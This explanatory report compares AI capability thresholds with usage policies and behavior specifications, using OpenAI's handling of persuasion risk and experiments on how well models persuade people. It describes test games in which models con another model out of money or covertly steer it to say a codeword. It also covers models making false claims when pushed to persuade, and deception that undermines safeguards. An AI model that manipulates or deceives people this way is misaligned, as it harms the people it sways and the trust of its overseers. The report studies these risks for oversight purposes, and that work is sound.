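# Usage Policies and Model Behavior Specifications as Substitutes for Capability Thresholds

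## What separates a capability threshold from a usage policy or a behavior specification?

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish frontier safety frameworks, in which they name the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they must do when a model has them. These frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are described levels of ability. Once a model reaches a threshold, the developer must have stated safeguards in place. A usage policy contains the rules customers accept about what they may do with a model, while a behavior specification describes how the model itself should respond. Developers also police misuse after release by looking for forbidden use and stopping it, often by closing accounts.

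Developers choose among these four according to the risk. OpenAI handles biological weapons through a threshold. Since April 2025 it has handled persuasion, the risk that a model changes people's beliefs or actions, through the other three, whereas Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation. Whether that choice matters depends on what a threshold requires a developer to do, which is easiest to see in a single release.

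### One release under the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is now in its second version, dated 15 April. It covers only what OpenAI calls severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets thresholds for three areas of capability, called Tracked Categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability of AI to speed up AI research). Each category has two levels, High for a model that significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical for a model that opens an unprecedented route.

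In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's High capability threshold when it can give people with only a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI compares that help with what the same people could do with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, so a model that only repeats what a search engine offered then would not meet the threshold.

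Fortune (2025) reported in July that ChatGPT agent was the first product OpenAI had placed at this level. The system carries out tasks for a user by operating a web browser, running code and drawing on connected sources such as the user's Google Drive. The framework sets out steps for a release of this kind.

OpenAI starts with automated tests, called scalable evaluations, which it runs before release on every model its framework covers. The framework covers each frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, agents that substantially advance the frontier, and changes such as letting customers fine-tune an existing model. The biology tests, written by specialists, follow the making of a weapon through five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and include questions on troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Because refusals could hide an ability, the testers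 use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses on safety grounds and give it the best supporting software available. For each test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that suggests the model may have reached the capability level in question. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model.

Staff compile the scores into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can then conclude whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it needs more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", which might be a laboratory study or an attempt by outside experts to get the model to give harmful help.

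The group doesn't decide on the scores alone; it also considers factors such as how sound the tests were. OpenAI applied the High safeguards to ChatGPT agent even though it said in the *ChatGPT agent system card*, the report published with the product, that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. On the dangerous-capability tests, the model performed much like earlier models such as o3, which OpenAI had not placed at High, according to *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, cited OpenAI's decision as the sort of precaution other developers should copy. OpenAI used nearly the same wording for its next major model in the *GPT-5* system card, and later extended the High rating to its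 Instant series with *GPT-5.5 Instant*.

OpenAI must have strong security controls around a model rated High in biology, and it must have safeguards against misuse before anyone outside the company gets access. Staff describe these safeguards in a Safeguards Report, which covers each way misuse of this particular release could cause harm, the safeguards that address it, how well they work, what risk remains, and any notable limits of the information. The Safety Advisory Group reads this alongside the Capabilities Report. It can recommend release, ask for further testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. Much of the work carries over from one model to the next, and OpenAI expects that most releases will need few new safeguards. This step became more important with ChatGPT agent. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* points out that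 OpenAI was for the first time calling a system safe because of its safeguards, whereas earlier it could point to a lack of dangerous ability.

The group makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster" under the framework. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board is above leadership. The committee can observe the process and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision, but the committee does not have to review each release. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for sensitive information, and may report suspected breaches.

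For major releases, OpenAI also promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each Tracked Category and its reasons for releasing the model. For models above the High threshold, it promises to include information about the safeguards. It may redact or summarize any of this to protect safety or intellectual property.

How well the procedure works depends on the people who carry it out, and under the framework, leadership decides what resources they get. The Financial Times reported in 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

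The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer.

At the Critical level, the duties begin earlier, during development. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, long before its models came near such abilities. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, as OpenAI's *Path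 to Astra* reported. Between those dates, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment more fully. It was still applying version 2's thresholds to Astra.

### Rules for customers and rules for models

The other instruments differ from a threshold in whom they bind and in what brings them into play.

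| Instrument | Whom it binds | When it acts | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The developer | Before release, and at the Critical level during development | A finding that a model has reached a described level of ability |
| Usage policy | The customer | As long as the customer uses the service | A use that the policy forbids |
| Behavior specification | The model, by way of training | During training, then in each response | The request and the instructions that come with it |
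| Misuse policing | The customer, through the developer's enforcement | After release | A sign of forbidden use, such as an automated flag or a user's report |

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid many uses, including weapons development, fraud, political campaigning, lobbying and election interference. Customers who break the rules may lose access and can appeal. OpenAI grants approved partners exceptions to some bans, case by case. None of this depends on how capable the model is. The ban on developing weapons applies equally to customers of weak and strong models, and OpenAI does not have to test anything before it applies.

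OpenAI's usage policy once required developers to submit applications built on its models for review before launch. The review covered the application rather than the model. In October 2022 OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval if they complied with its policies. Two weeks later it dropped registration and turned to a mix of automated and manual monitoring. It still requires prior approval in a few cases, such as national security uses and services that pass on direct access to its models.

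OpenAI's behavior specification, the Model Spec, first appeared in 2024, and the current edition dates from 29 October 2026. It organizes its guidance around underlying values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimizing harm, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, described how the Spec worked at that time. Some provisions were hard rules that no user or customer could switch off, mostly prohibitions aimed at catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and lawbreaking. Others were defaults, such as tone, that a user could change by asking. When instructions conflicted, the model was to follow the one with higher authority, so a hard rule would override a user's request for help with a bomb.

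Such a document binds a model only in a loose sense. OpenAI writes the Spec mainly for human readers, then trains models toward it and tests how closely they follow it. The text usually describes behavior somewhere between the present and three months ahead, and OpenAI acknowledges that the models in use do not yet fully match it. A few passages bind the company, such as its promise that in its own products, including ChatGPT, it will never use system messages (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity.

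Developers enforce a usage policy by policing misuse, which begins only after customers have access to the model. Automated systems flag suspicious requests, and investigators follow up on patterns across accounts. One target is influence operations, which are coordinated, deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them. OpenAI describes some of the misuse it has found and stopped in threat reports. Its *Safety* news page lists a post of 8 October 2026 on disrupting "false front" operations.

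### The same tools on both sides

Capability thresholds mostly rely on the same kinds of protection as usage policies and behavior specifications. The Preparedness Framework describes three kinds of claim that OpenAI can make to show that malicious users will not cause severe harm with a High-capability model. The first is robustness, which means that users cannot get the dangerous help, for instance because OpenAI has trained the model to refuse and the refusals withstand jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around them). The second is usage monitoring, which means that the model may sometimes help, but automated systems and human reviewers catch the user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. The third is trusted access, which means that OpenAI gives the capability only to people it has reason to believe will not abuse it.

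OpenAI's safeguards for capability thresholds overlap with its usage policies and behavior specification. Its examples of monitoring include blocking people and organizations that violate the usage policies, and its examples of trusted access include special usage policies that reserve stronger capabilities for vetted customers. OpenAI can also argue that a model will not cause severe harm of its own accord by showing that it adheres to a Model Spec that rules out the routes to that harm. A refusal or an account ban can therefore be a safeguard for the High biology threshold and also enforce an everyday rule against fraud.

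The difference is in what OpenAI has to establish before releasing a model. For each safeguard a threshold requires, staff must choose how to measure its effectiveness and what level is good enough. The framework's examples of measurements include how much effort a successful jailbreak takes, how many harmful requests a monitor misses, how long OpenAI needs to patch a known jailbreak, and how many accounts a banned user could open without detection. The Safety Advisory Group must then judge whether the safeguards are sufficient as a whole, and if they are not, OpenAI should not release the model. OpenAI may run similar measurements on its protections against political manipulation, but the framework does not require it to find them sufficient before release, because persuasion is no longer a Tracked Category.

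This burden of proof is lighter than it may sound. OpenAI calls its lists of safeguards and measurements illustrative, so the staff responsible for a release choose their own. Outsiders test the safeguards only if OpenAI thinks the release warrants it and good testers are available. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, says the new text explains more clearly how tests and safeguards fit together. But it objects that the text hardly specifies how much assurance the safeguards must give, and concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment". The objection has force, because the operative standard is "sufficiently minimize" and the framework attaches no number to it. Still, somebody must apply that standard in a written report before release, which is different from having no such step.

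### Four tests for comparing them

The tools overlap so much that a comparison has to look at the obligations around them. Four tests can be used, each applied to both what a developer has written down and what it does.

1. Control before release. Can the instrument delay or stop a model while the developer still has it to itself, and who holds that power?
2. Measurable triggers. Has the developer fixed in advance some observable result that sets its duties in motion? A good trigger is one where two people with the same evidence would agree on whether the model, or the customer, has set it off.
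3. Reporting to outsiders. What must the developer disclose, to whom and how soon? The amount of detail matters here, since a reader who sees only a conclusion cannot check it.
4. Accountability. If the developer breaks its promise, or rewrites it shortly before it would start to hurt, who can call the developer to account, and what can a board, a regulator, a court or a customer then make it do?

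## How did persuasion leave OpenAI's safety framework, and what replaced it?

OpenAI is the natural case for comparing capability thresholds with usage policies and behavior specifications, because it has used both approaches for persuasion. From December 2023 to April 2025 it rated how persuasive its models were, and the rating could block a release. It then relied on its Model Spec, usage policies and misuse investigators to manage the risk. In May 2026 it brought back the dangerous part of persuasion, under the name "harmful manipulation", in a document written to meet new laws.

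### The four levels of 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), model autonomy, and persuasion. OpenAI wrote it for catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill many people. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently written that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*.

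OpenAI defined each level of the scale by the kind of human persuasion that a model could make easy to produce. It reasoned that strong persuasion, such as a one-to-one conversation with a grassroots campaigner or a highly polished podcast, is rare among people because it takes a lot of work. A model could produce anything up to its own level of skill with almost no effort.

| Level | What the model can produce | OpenAI's reason for the level |
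|---|---|---|
| Low | Content about as persuasive as a low-quality article | Such articles are already very common and have little impact |
| Medium | Content about as persuasive as typical human work, such as an op-ed in a reputable outlet or a talk with a randomly chosen person | It would significantly help biased journalism, get-out-the-vote campaigns and ordinary scams |
| High | Content as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections and democratic outcomes |
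| Critical | Content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | It would be a powerful weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

OpenAI also put its tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving something away) in this category. It called its levels from Medium upward speculative and expected research to refine them. The levels needed refining because OpenAI gave no example of a country-wide change agent, even though the line between Medium and High decided whether it could release a model.

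OpenAI planned to rate each model twice with the same tests, once without safeguards and once with them. With safeguards in place, a model had to score Medium or below to be released and High or below to be developed further. Under the framework's governance rules, restricting a model to trusted parties could count as a safeguard that brought its score down from High to Medium (OpenAI, 2023). Because a score above Medium in any one category blocked release, OpenAI would, on paper, have had to hold back a sufficiently persuasive model even if it was harmless in biology and hacking.

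### What OpenAI tested, and what it found

OpenAI ran its most careful persuasion tests early, for the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). Researchers set thresholds in advance and measured whether the model changed real people's opinions. In the text study, participants read articles written by GPT-4o or talked to a GPT-4o chatbot about selected political topics, and the researchers compared the effect with that of articles by professional writers. The AI versions were no more persuasive overall, but they did better than the human-written articles in three of twelve cases, which put text marginally into the Medium risk category.

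The voice study covered more than 3,800 people in US states where three election forecasters rated the Senate race safe. Participants listened to an audio clip or held a conversation, with either GPT-4o or a human supplying the voice, and the researchers measured the effect on hypothetical party preferences. GPT-4o's clips had 78% of the effect of human clips, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of human conversations. OpenAI put the effect a week later at 0.8% for AI conversations and −0.72% for AI clips, so almost none of it remained. At the end of the study, participants heard clips arguing the opposite side, to undo any persuasion. OpenAI rated the persuasion risk from voice as Low.

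OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended rating GPT-4o "borderline medium" for persuasion and Low for the other three categories. Because the highest category set the overall score, the persuasion rating alone made the model Medium risk.

By early 2025 OpenAI had changed its methods. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* describes four tests, none of which measured a change of opinion:

- ChangeMyView takes its name from a Reddit forum with four million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. OpenAI had models write replies to existing posts. Human raters then scored the persuasiveness of model replies and of persuasive human replies from 1 to 5, for 3,000 ratings in all. The result is the chance that a random model reply gets a higher rating than a random human one.
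- In a comparison of political writing, people saw two short social media messages by different models, arguing for the same side, and chose the more persuasive one. The prompts asked for a range of tactics, including sarcasm, disparagement and logical argument.
- MakeMePay is a game between two models. One plays a con artist, while the other, always GPT-4o, plays someone who has just received $100 and should spend it rationally. The con artist tries to get a payment, over 1,000 conversations.
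- MakeMeSay is also a game against GPT-4o. The tested model gets a secret codeword, such as "crate", and must lead GPT-4o into using it. It wins only if GPT-4o cannot guess the codeword afterwards.

On the ChangeMyView test, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini scored between the 80th and 90th percentile of human replies. OpenAI would have considered a score well above the 95th percentile clearly superhuman. The models differed only slightly on the political writing test, with o1 beating GPT-4o 53.3% of the time and GPT-4o beating o3-mini. OpenAI concluded that o3-mini wrote about as persuasively as people do but did not outperform top human writers, and rated it Medium.

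OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* used three of these tests again, on an agent that browses the web and writes long reports. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* used only the two games. OpenAI rated both systems Medium for persuasion.

| Model | ChangeMyView | MakeMePay: conversations with a payment | MakeMePay: share of the money obtained | MakeMeSay: games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, without safeguards | 80th–90th percentile | 79% | 9% | 73% |
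| Deep research, without browsing | 80th–90th percentile | 36% | 21% | 24% |
| GPT-4.5 | Not reported | 57% | Below 21% | 72% |

These numbers are hard to turn into a level of danger. The MakeMePay ranking depends on whether one counts payments or dollars. GPT-4.5 often got paid because it had adopted the strategy of asking for only two or three dollars, so it collected less in total than deep research. OpenAI had remarked that success at MakeMeSay seemed to correlate with a model's intelligence, but deep research did worse at the game than GPT-4o, despite being far better than o3-mini at harder hacking problems. A model's success at fooling GPT-4o in a role-play also may not predict much about its success with a voter. Over time, the tests involved real people less: the GPT-4o studies measured their opinions, ChangeMyView used their ratings, and the GPT-4.5 card reported only games between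 models.

In the system cards for deep research and GPT-4.5, OpenAI wrote that it was reconsidering its approach to persuasion, because real-world persuasion depends not only on the writing but also on how someone personalizes the content, how widely they distribute it and how people encounter it over time. OpenAI added that the influence operations it had caught often relied on repeated exposure or emotional reliance, which tests based on a single reply or a short game can't capture.

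OpenAI also defended the release of deep research by pointing to how it offered the product rather than how persuasive the system was. Deep research was slow and expensive and had low usage limits, so anyone planning a mass campaign would probably choose a cheaper, faster model. This argument would no longer hold once the same ability became cheap, a prospect that had been the starting point for the 2023 scale.

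OpenAI said its persuasion research was unrelated to the reason it had not yet offered deep research through its API, the interface that lets developers build on its models, according to an update to TechCrunch's *Why OpenAI isn’t bringing deep research to its API just yet*. OpenAI's paper on the system had seemed to connect the two, but the company said the wording was wrong. OpenAI rated persuasion Medium or lower in all four of these system cards, so persuasion did not trigger the rule against releasing a model rated High in any of them.

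### The removal in April 2025

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, of 15 April 2025, came with an explicit test for what belongs in it. OpenAI now makes a capability a Tracked Category only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
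- Severe: a plausible scenario ends in severe harm as the framework defines it.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can prevent it from following.

OpenAI kept the 2023 dollar figure in its definition of severe harm but changed "many" people to thousands. Most of the changes were to the other criteria and to OpenAI's judgment of what meets them.

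Version 2 also created Research Categories for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria. For these, OpenAI promises to work on threat models (accounts of how the harm would come about) and better tests, and to share summaries of its findings where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can recommend changes to the framework. Most of what OpenAI took out of the old categories went into the Research Categories, including nuclear and radiological capabilities and the parts of model autonomy that did not become the new self-improvement category.

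In version 2, persuasion is on neither list. Traces of the old category survive in two Research Categories. One covers social engineering by a model that carries out an attack on its own, and the other covers deception that undermines a model's safeguards. The framework does not cover a model's ability to change ordinary people's minds at scale, so it does not require OpenAI to develop a better test for that ability. This is odd because OpenAI had said in two system cards that it was looking for a better way to assess the risk.

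OpenAI explains the removal in one four-sentence paragraph, most of which describes what it does about persuasion elsewhere. Under the Model Spec, it prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. It also studies its models' persuasive and "relational" capabilities, including their effect on emotional well-being, and investigates misuse. It believes that many of the challenges need society-wide solutions, and points to its work on labeling the origin of digital content through the industry body C2PA and state bills in Florida and California. Only the last sentence gives a reason for the removal, which is that the framework deals with severe harms as OpenAI defines them, and "Persuasion category risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion."

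OpenAI did not say which of the five criteria persuasion fails, or why a risk it had tracked as potentially catastrophic for sixteen months no longer qualified. It said more about nuclear weapons, explaining that the necessary expertise is classified, that fissile material is hard to get, and that nobody can study the risk fully outside a classified setting. Readers can dispute those reasons, but they can only guess why OpenAI removed persuasion, and whether the criteria actually exclude it is a separate question.

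Both the framework's change log and the announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), list three measures that would address persuasion from then on: the Model Spec, the ban on using OpenAI's tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and OpenAI's continuing investigation of misuse, including influence operations. All three are mainly about politics, whereas the old scale had also covered scams, marketing and the extraction of secrets. OpenAI's usage policy forbids fraud, but the announcement did not present that rule as part of the replacement.

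The arrangement OpenAI called a replacement was mostly its existing safeguards without the threshold. OpenAI had already listed most of these tools among deep research's safeguards. It had trained the model to refuse political persuasion tasks, was monitoring for persuasion risks, and ran targeted investigations of suspected influence operations and improper political activity. In the GPT-4o card, it had also cited its usage policies, which banned deceiving others, while some technical safeguards were still in development.

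No model in the four cards had reached that threshold, since every persuasion rating was Low or Medium. Version 2 also abolished those two levels, which OpenAI said had played no operational part in its work. Models with such scores had needed no special safeguards, and would still have needed none if persuasion had stayed in the framework. By removing persuasion, OpenAI gave up both the limit and the regular testing that would have shown its models getting closer to it.

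OpenAI may still test persuasion. After the framework changed on 15 April, OpenAI's promise to publish results for major releases covered only the Tracked Categories, so including a persuasion score in a system card became voluntary. The system card for the new models o3 and o4-mini is dated the next day, 16 April (OpenAI, 2025).

### Reactions at the time

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI would stop assessing models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people. The framework does not state this outright. In it, OpenAI removes the duty to test and promises further study of persuasion, but does not specify when that study would happen or what might follow from it.

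Expert opinion was divided. Several people praised OpenAI for publishing the update and liked its clearer categories. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was happy with the update overall but objected that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. The best defense of the decision on persuasion came from a safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke anonymously because his employer had not authorized him to comment. He told Goldman and Kahn that it was reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through terms of service, because the risk is difficult to evaluate before release and is vaguer and more ambivalent than help with a chemical attack or a hack. OpenAI's own scores support his claim that the risk is difficult to evaluate. On ambivalence, Goldman and Kahn mention research from Cornell and MIT that found talking with a chatbot could lead people to question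 conspiracy theories, an effect that a test of persuasiveness alone would count as dangerous.

Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI who had founded an organization to fight manipulated media, called the downgrade a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, who worked on AI ethics at Brookings and two other institutes, said that OpenAI had ignored context. She argued that persuasion may be an existential danger to particular people, such as children, those who know little about AI, or those who live under authoritarian governments. Her objection is to the definition of severe harm, which is based on deaths, grave injuries and dollars and so covers little of the harm she describes. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe was more cautious. He thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its usage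 policies, and that it was not yet clear how this would work in politics.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies lowered the priority of certain risks just as their systems were "inching up" on them. The published persuasion scores neither show a steady climb nor rule one out, since four models had the same range on ChangeMyView and the game results varied erratically. After April 2025, the framework no longer required the tests that could settle the question. Bogen also said that companies sometimes avoid safety reports by saying that a model is not at the frontier. OpenAI had done so that same week with GPT-4.1.

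### Harmful manipulation in the 2026 document

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI supplemented the Preparedness Framework with the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations under California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. The new document covers four kinds of "systemic" risk: cyber offense, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It also sets a far lower bar for severity than the Preparedness Framework, covering any foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident.

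OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as risks from "the strategic distortion of human behavior", such as influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate the public or undermine democracy. The 2023 category covered changing people's beliefs or actions by any means, so a model's ability to talk people out of a conspiracy theory would have raised its score. The new definition avoids that problem because it depends on what someone uses the model for, but it therefore no longer describes a level of ability that a test before release could detect.

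The entry on harmful manipulation is one short paragraph with no tiers, while the entries on cyber offense, weapons and loss of control each have three tiers that describe what a model can do and give examples. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" because the field is so new, but it had published a four-level scale for persuasion two and a half years earlier and had tested several models against it. It also published its tiers for loss of control, although it describes most of them as exploratory too.

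A second, more substantial explanation is that OpenAI thinks measures such as monitoring after release may suit these risks better than model evaluations beforehand. In an earlier passage, it writes more firmly that many of the risks from harmful manipulation "are best addressed" that way. OpenAI took the same position in April 2025, but here it adds a reason, and its argument resembles what the anonymous researcher had told Fortune. An influence operation depends on fake accounts, distribution and persistence, which investigators can observe only once the operation is running.

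OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining systemic risk exceeds acceptable levels, and that promise formally includes manipulation. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable by reviewing the tiers for each category, and manipulation has none. It also estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks, while its method for manipulation is still in the early stages of development. When OpenAI (2026) announced the new document, it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks and did not add persuasion to it.

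For EU purposes, however, the Frontier Governance Framework is only the public summary of a longer safety and security framework. The longer document may contain tiers for manipulation that OpenAI has not published, although OpenAI's description of its progress makes it unlikely that they are finished.

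## Is persuasion unfit for a capability threshold?

OpenAI requires a Tracked Category to meet all five of its criteria, so failing one is enough to exclude persuasion. Persuasion appears to meet two of them, because it could plausibly lead to severe harm and because skilled one-to-one persuasion at the price of running a machine did not exist in 2021. Researchers can also measure how persuasive a model is, although they have not shown that the result tracks severe harm. The main doubts are whether the harm is severe in OpenAI's sense, and whether it is instantaneous or irremediable. This section begins with measurement because all of these judgments depend on experimental findings.

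### How a persuasion experiment works

Participants first rate how much they agree with a statement, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign them either to talk with a model instructed to argue for the statement or to a control group, which might chat with a model about something unrelated to politics. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is the average final rating in the first group minus that in the control group, usually adjusted for participants' initial ratings.

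Suppose the persuaded group's average rating ends at 62 and the control group's at 52. The effect is 10 percentage points, which could mean that everybody moved a little or that a few people moved a lot. It does not mean that a tenth of the participants changed sides. Some researchers count supporters instead, and in their results a 10-point effect does mean ten more supporters per hundred people.

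In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4o by measuring how much it changed people's opinions, but it later relied on raters' scores and games between models. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) criticized OpenAI's rating of the o1 model for relying on such measures, because how persuasive people find a message rarely correlates with how much it changes their opinions. The erratic scores that OpenAI published in early 2025 are therefore weak evidence that persuasion is hard to measure.

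### What the experiments found

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The average effect across the conditions they tested was 9.4 points. They estimated that a model with every advantage they had studied would reach 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

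The effect was smaller in a US presidential race. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the model's candidate rose by around 2 to 3 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and most among people who had opposed that candidate. Lin's team found larger shifts around national elections in Canada (about 1,500 participants) and Poland (about 2,100). The largest shift came among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. Participants knew that the model would try to persuade them, which Nature Asia's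 *Artificial intelligence* (2025) gives as a reason for caution in applying the results to real campaigns.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro et al., 2025) tested whether debaters are more persuasive when they have personal information about their opponent. In the study, 900 people held ten-minute debates on US political and social topics with either GPT-4 or another participant. Some of the human and AI debaters received their opponent's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. With this information, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human debater 64.4% of the time when the two were not equally persuasive. Without it, the study found no clear difference in persuasiveness between GPT-4 and humans. Human debaters were no more persuasive with the information than without it.

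Personalization looks less important in other experiments. In the much larger UK study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that it added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It also found no clear gain from interaction, which conflicts with the UK result on conversations.

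In experiments that Chen and colleagues published in May 2025, models only matched real campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) then tested seven newer models in two experiments with 19,145 people. Compared with a placebo, a conversation with a model raised the share of people who supported making illegal immigrants eligible for in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. In the second experiment, in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8.

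*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested models as recent as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 against skilled people. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but the models beat them by 4.6 points. The models beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and randomly recruited members of the public by 8.2.

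Some debaters came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they practiced against the model and saw what it would have written in their place. They narrowed the gap with the model but did not close it. The gap closed only when the researchers limited the model to the debaters' message length and writing speed. The model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them, so its advantage probably comes from the amount of information it can produce.

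Models can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. In the experiments with canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

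### What a test for a threshold would need

Size is a poor guide to how persuasive a model is. In the 2025 UK experiments, a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with a gain of only 1.6 points in persuasiveness. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points, although Hackenburg and colleagues believed they were the same size. The difference came from post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned to predict text.

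A prompt to argue with facts and evidence also raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. The researchers then trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised a small, openly available model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

A developer that tested only its new flagship models could therefore miss the largest gains. OpenAI applies its framework to updates that bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability. But if it has already placed a model below the High threshold, it ordinarily requires no further safety measures for a fine-tuned version unless it has reason to suspect such an increase. For persuasion, it would have to test the fine-tuned versions to know whether one had occurred. The result for the small model shows a different limit, since neither a threshold nor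 a usage policy at OpenAI can stop someone else from making an open model more persuasive.

The prompt can greatly change a model's score. When Chen and colleagues told models to rely on information, Claude Sonnet 4.5 became somewhat more persuasive, but GPT-5's effect fell from 20.4 points to 11.0. A developer that tried only this prompt would have measured about half of GPT-5's ability. OpenAI's rule that testers should draw out as much of a model's ability as they can would guard against this if the testers tried several approaches.

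Testers would need to check accuracy separately. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the claims in their experiments as accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to lower that share. The prompt to use information lowered it from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. The false claims were probably a by-product, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of both this study and Lin's, told Scientific American that a model has to start "grasping at straws" when it runs out of accurate evidence.

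In the debater experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had lied. Accuracy varied widely between models, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders. A model can therefore be both honest and very persuasive, and a test of honesty would not detect its persuasiveness.

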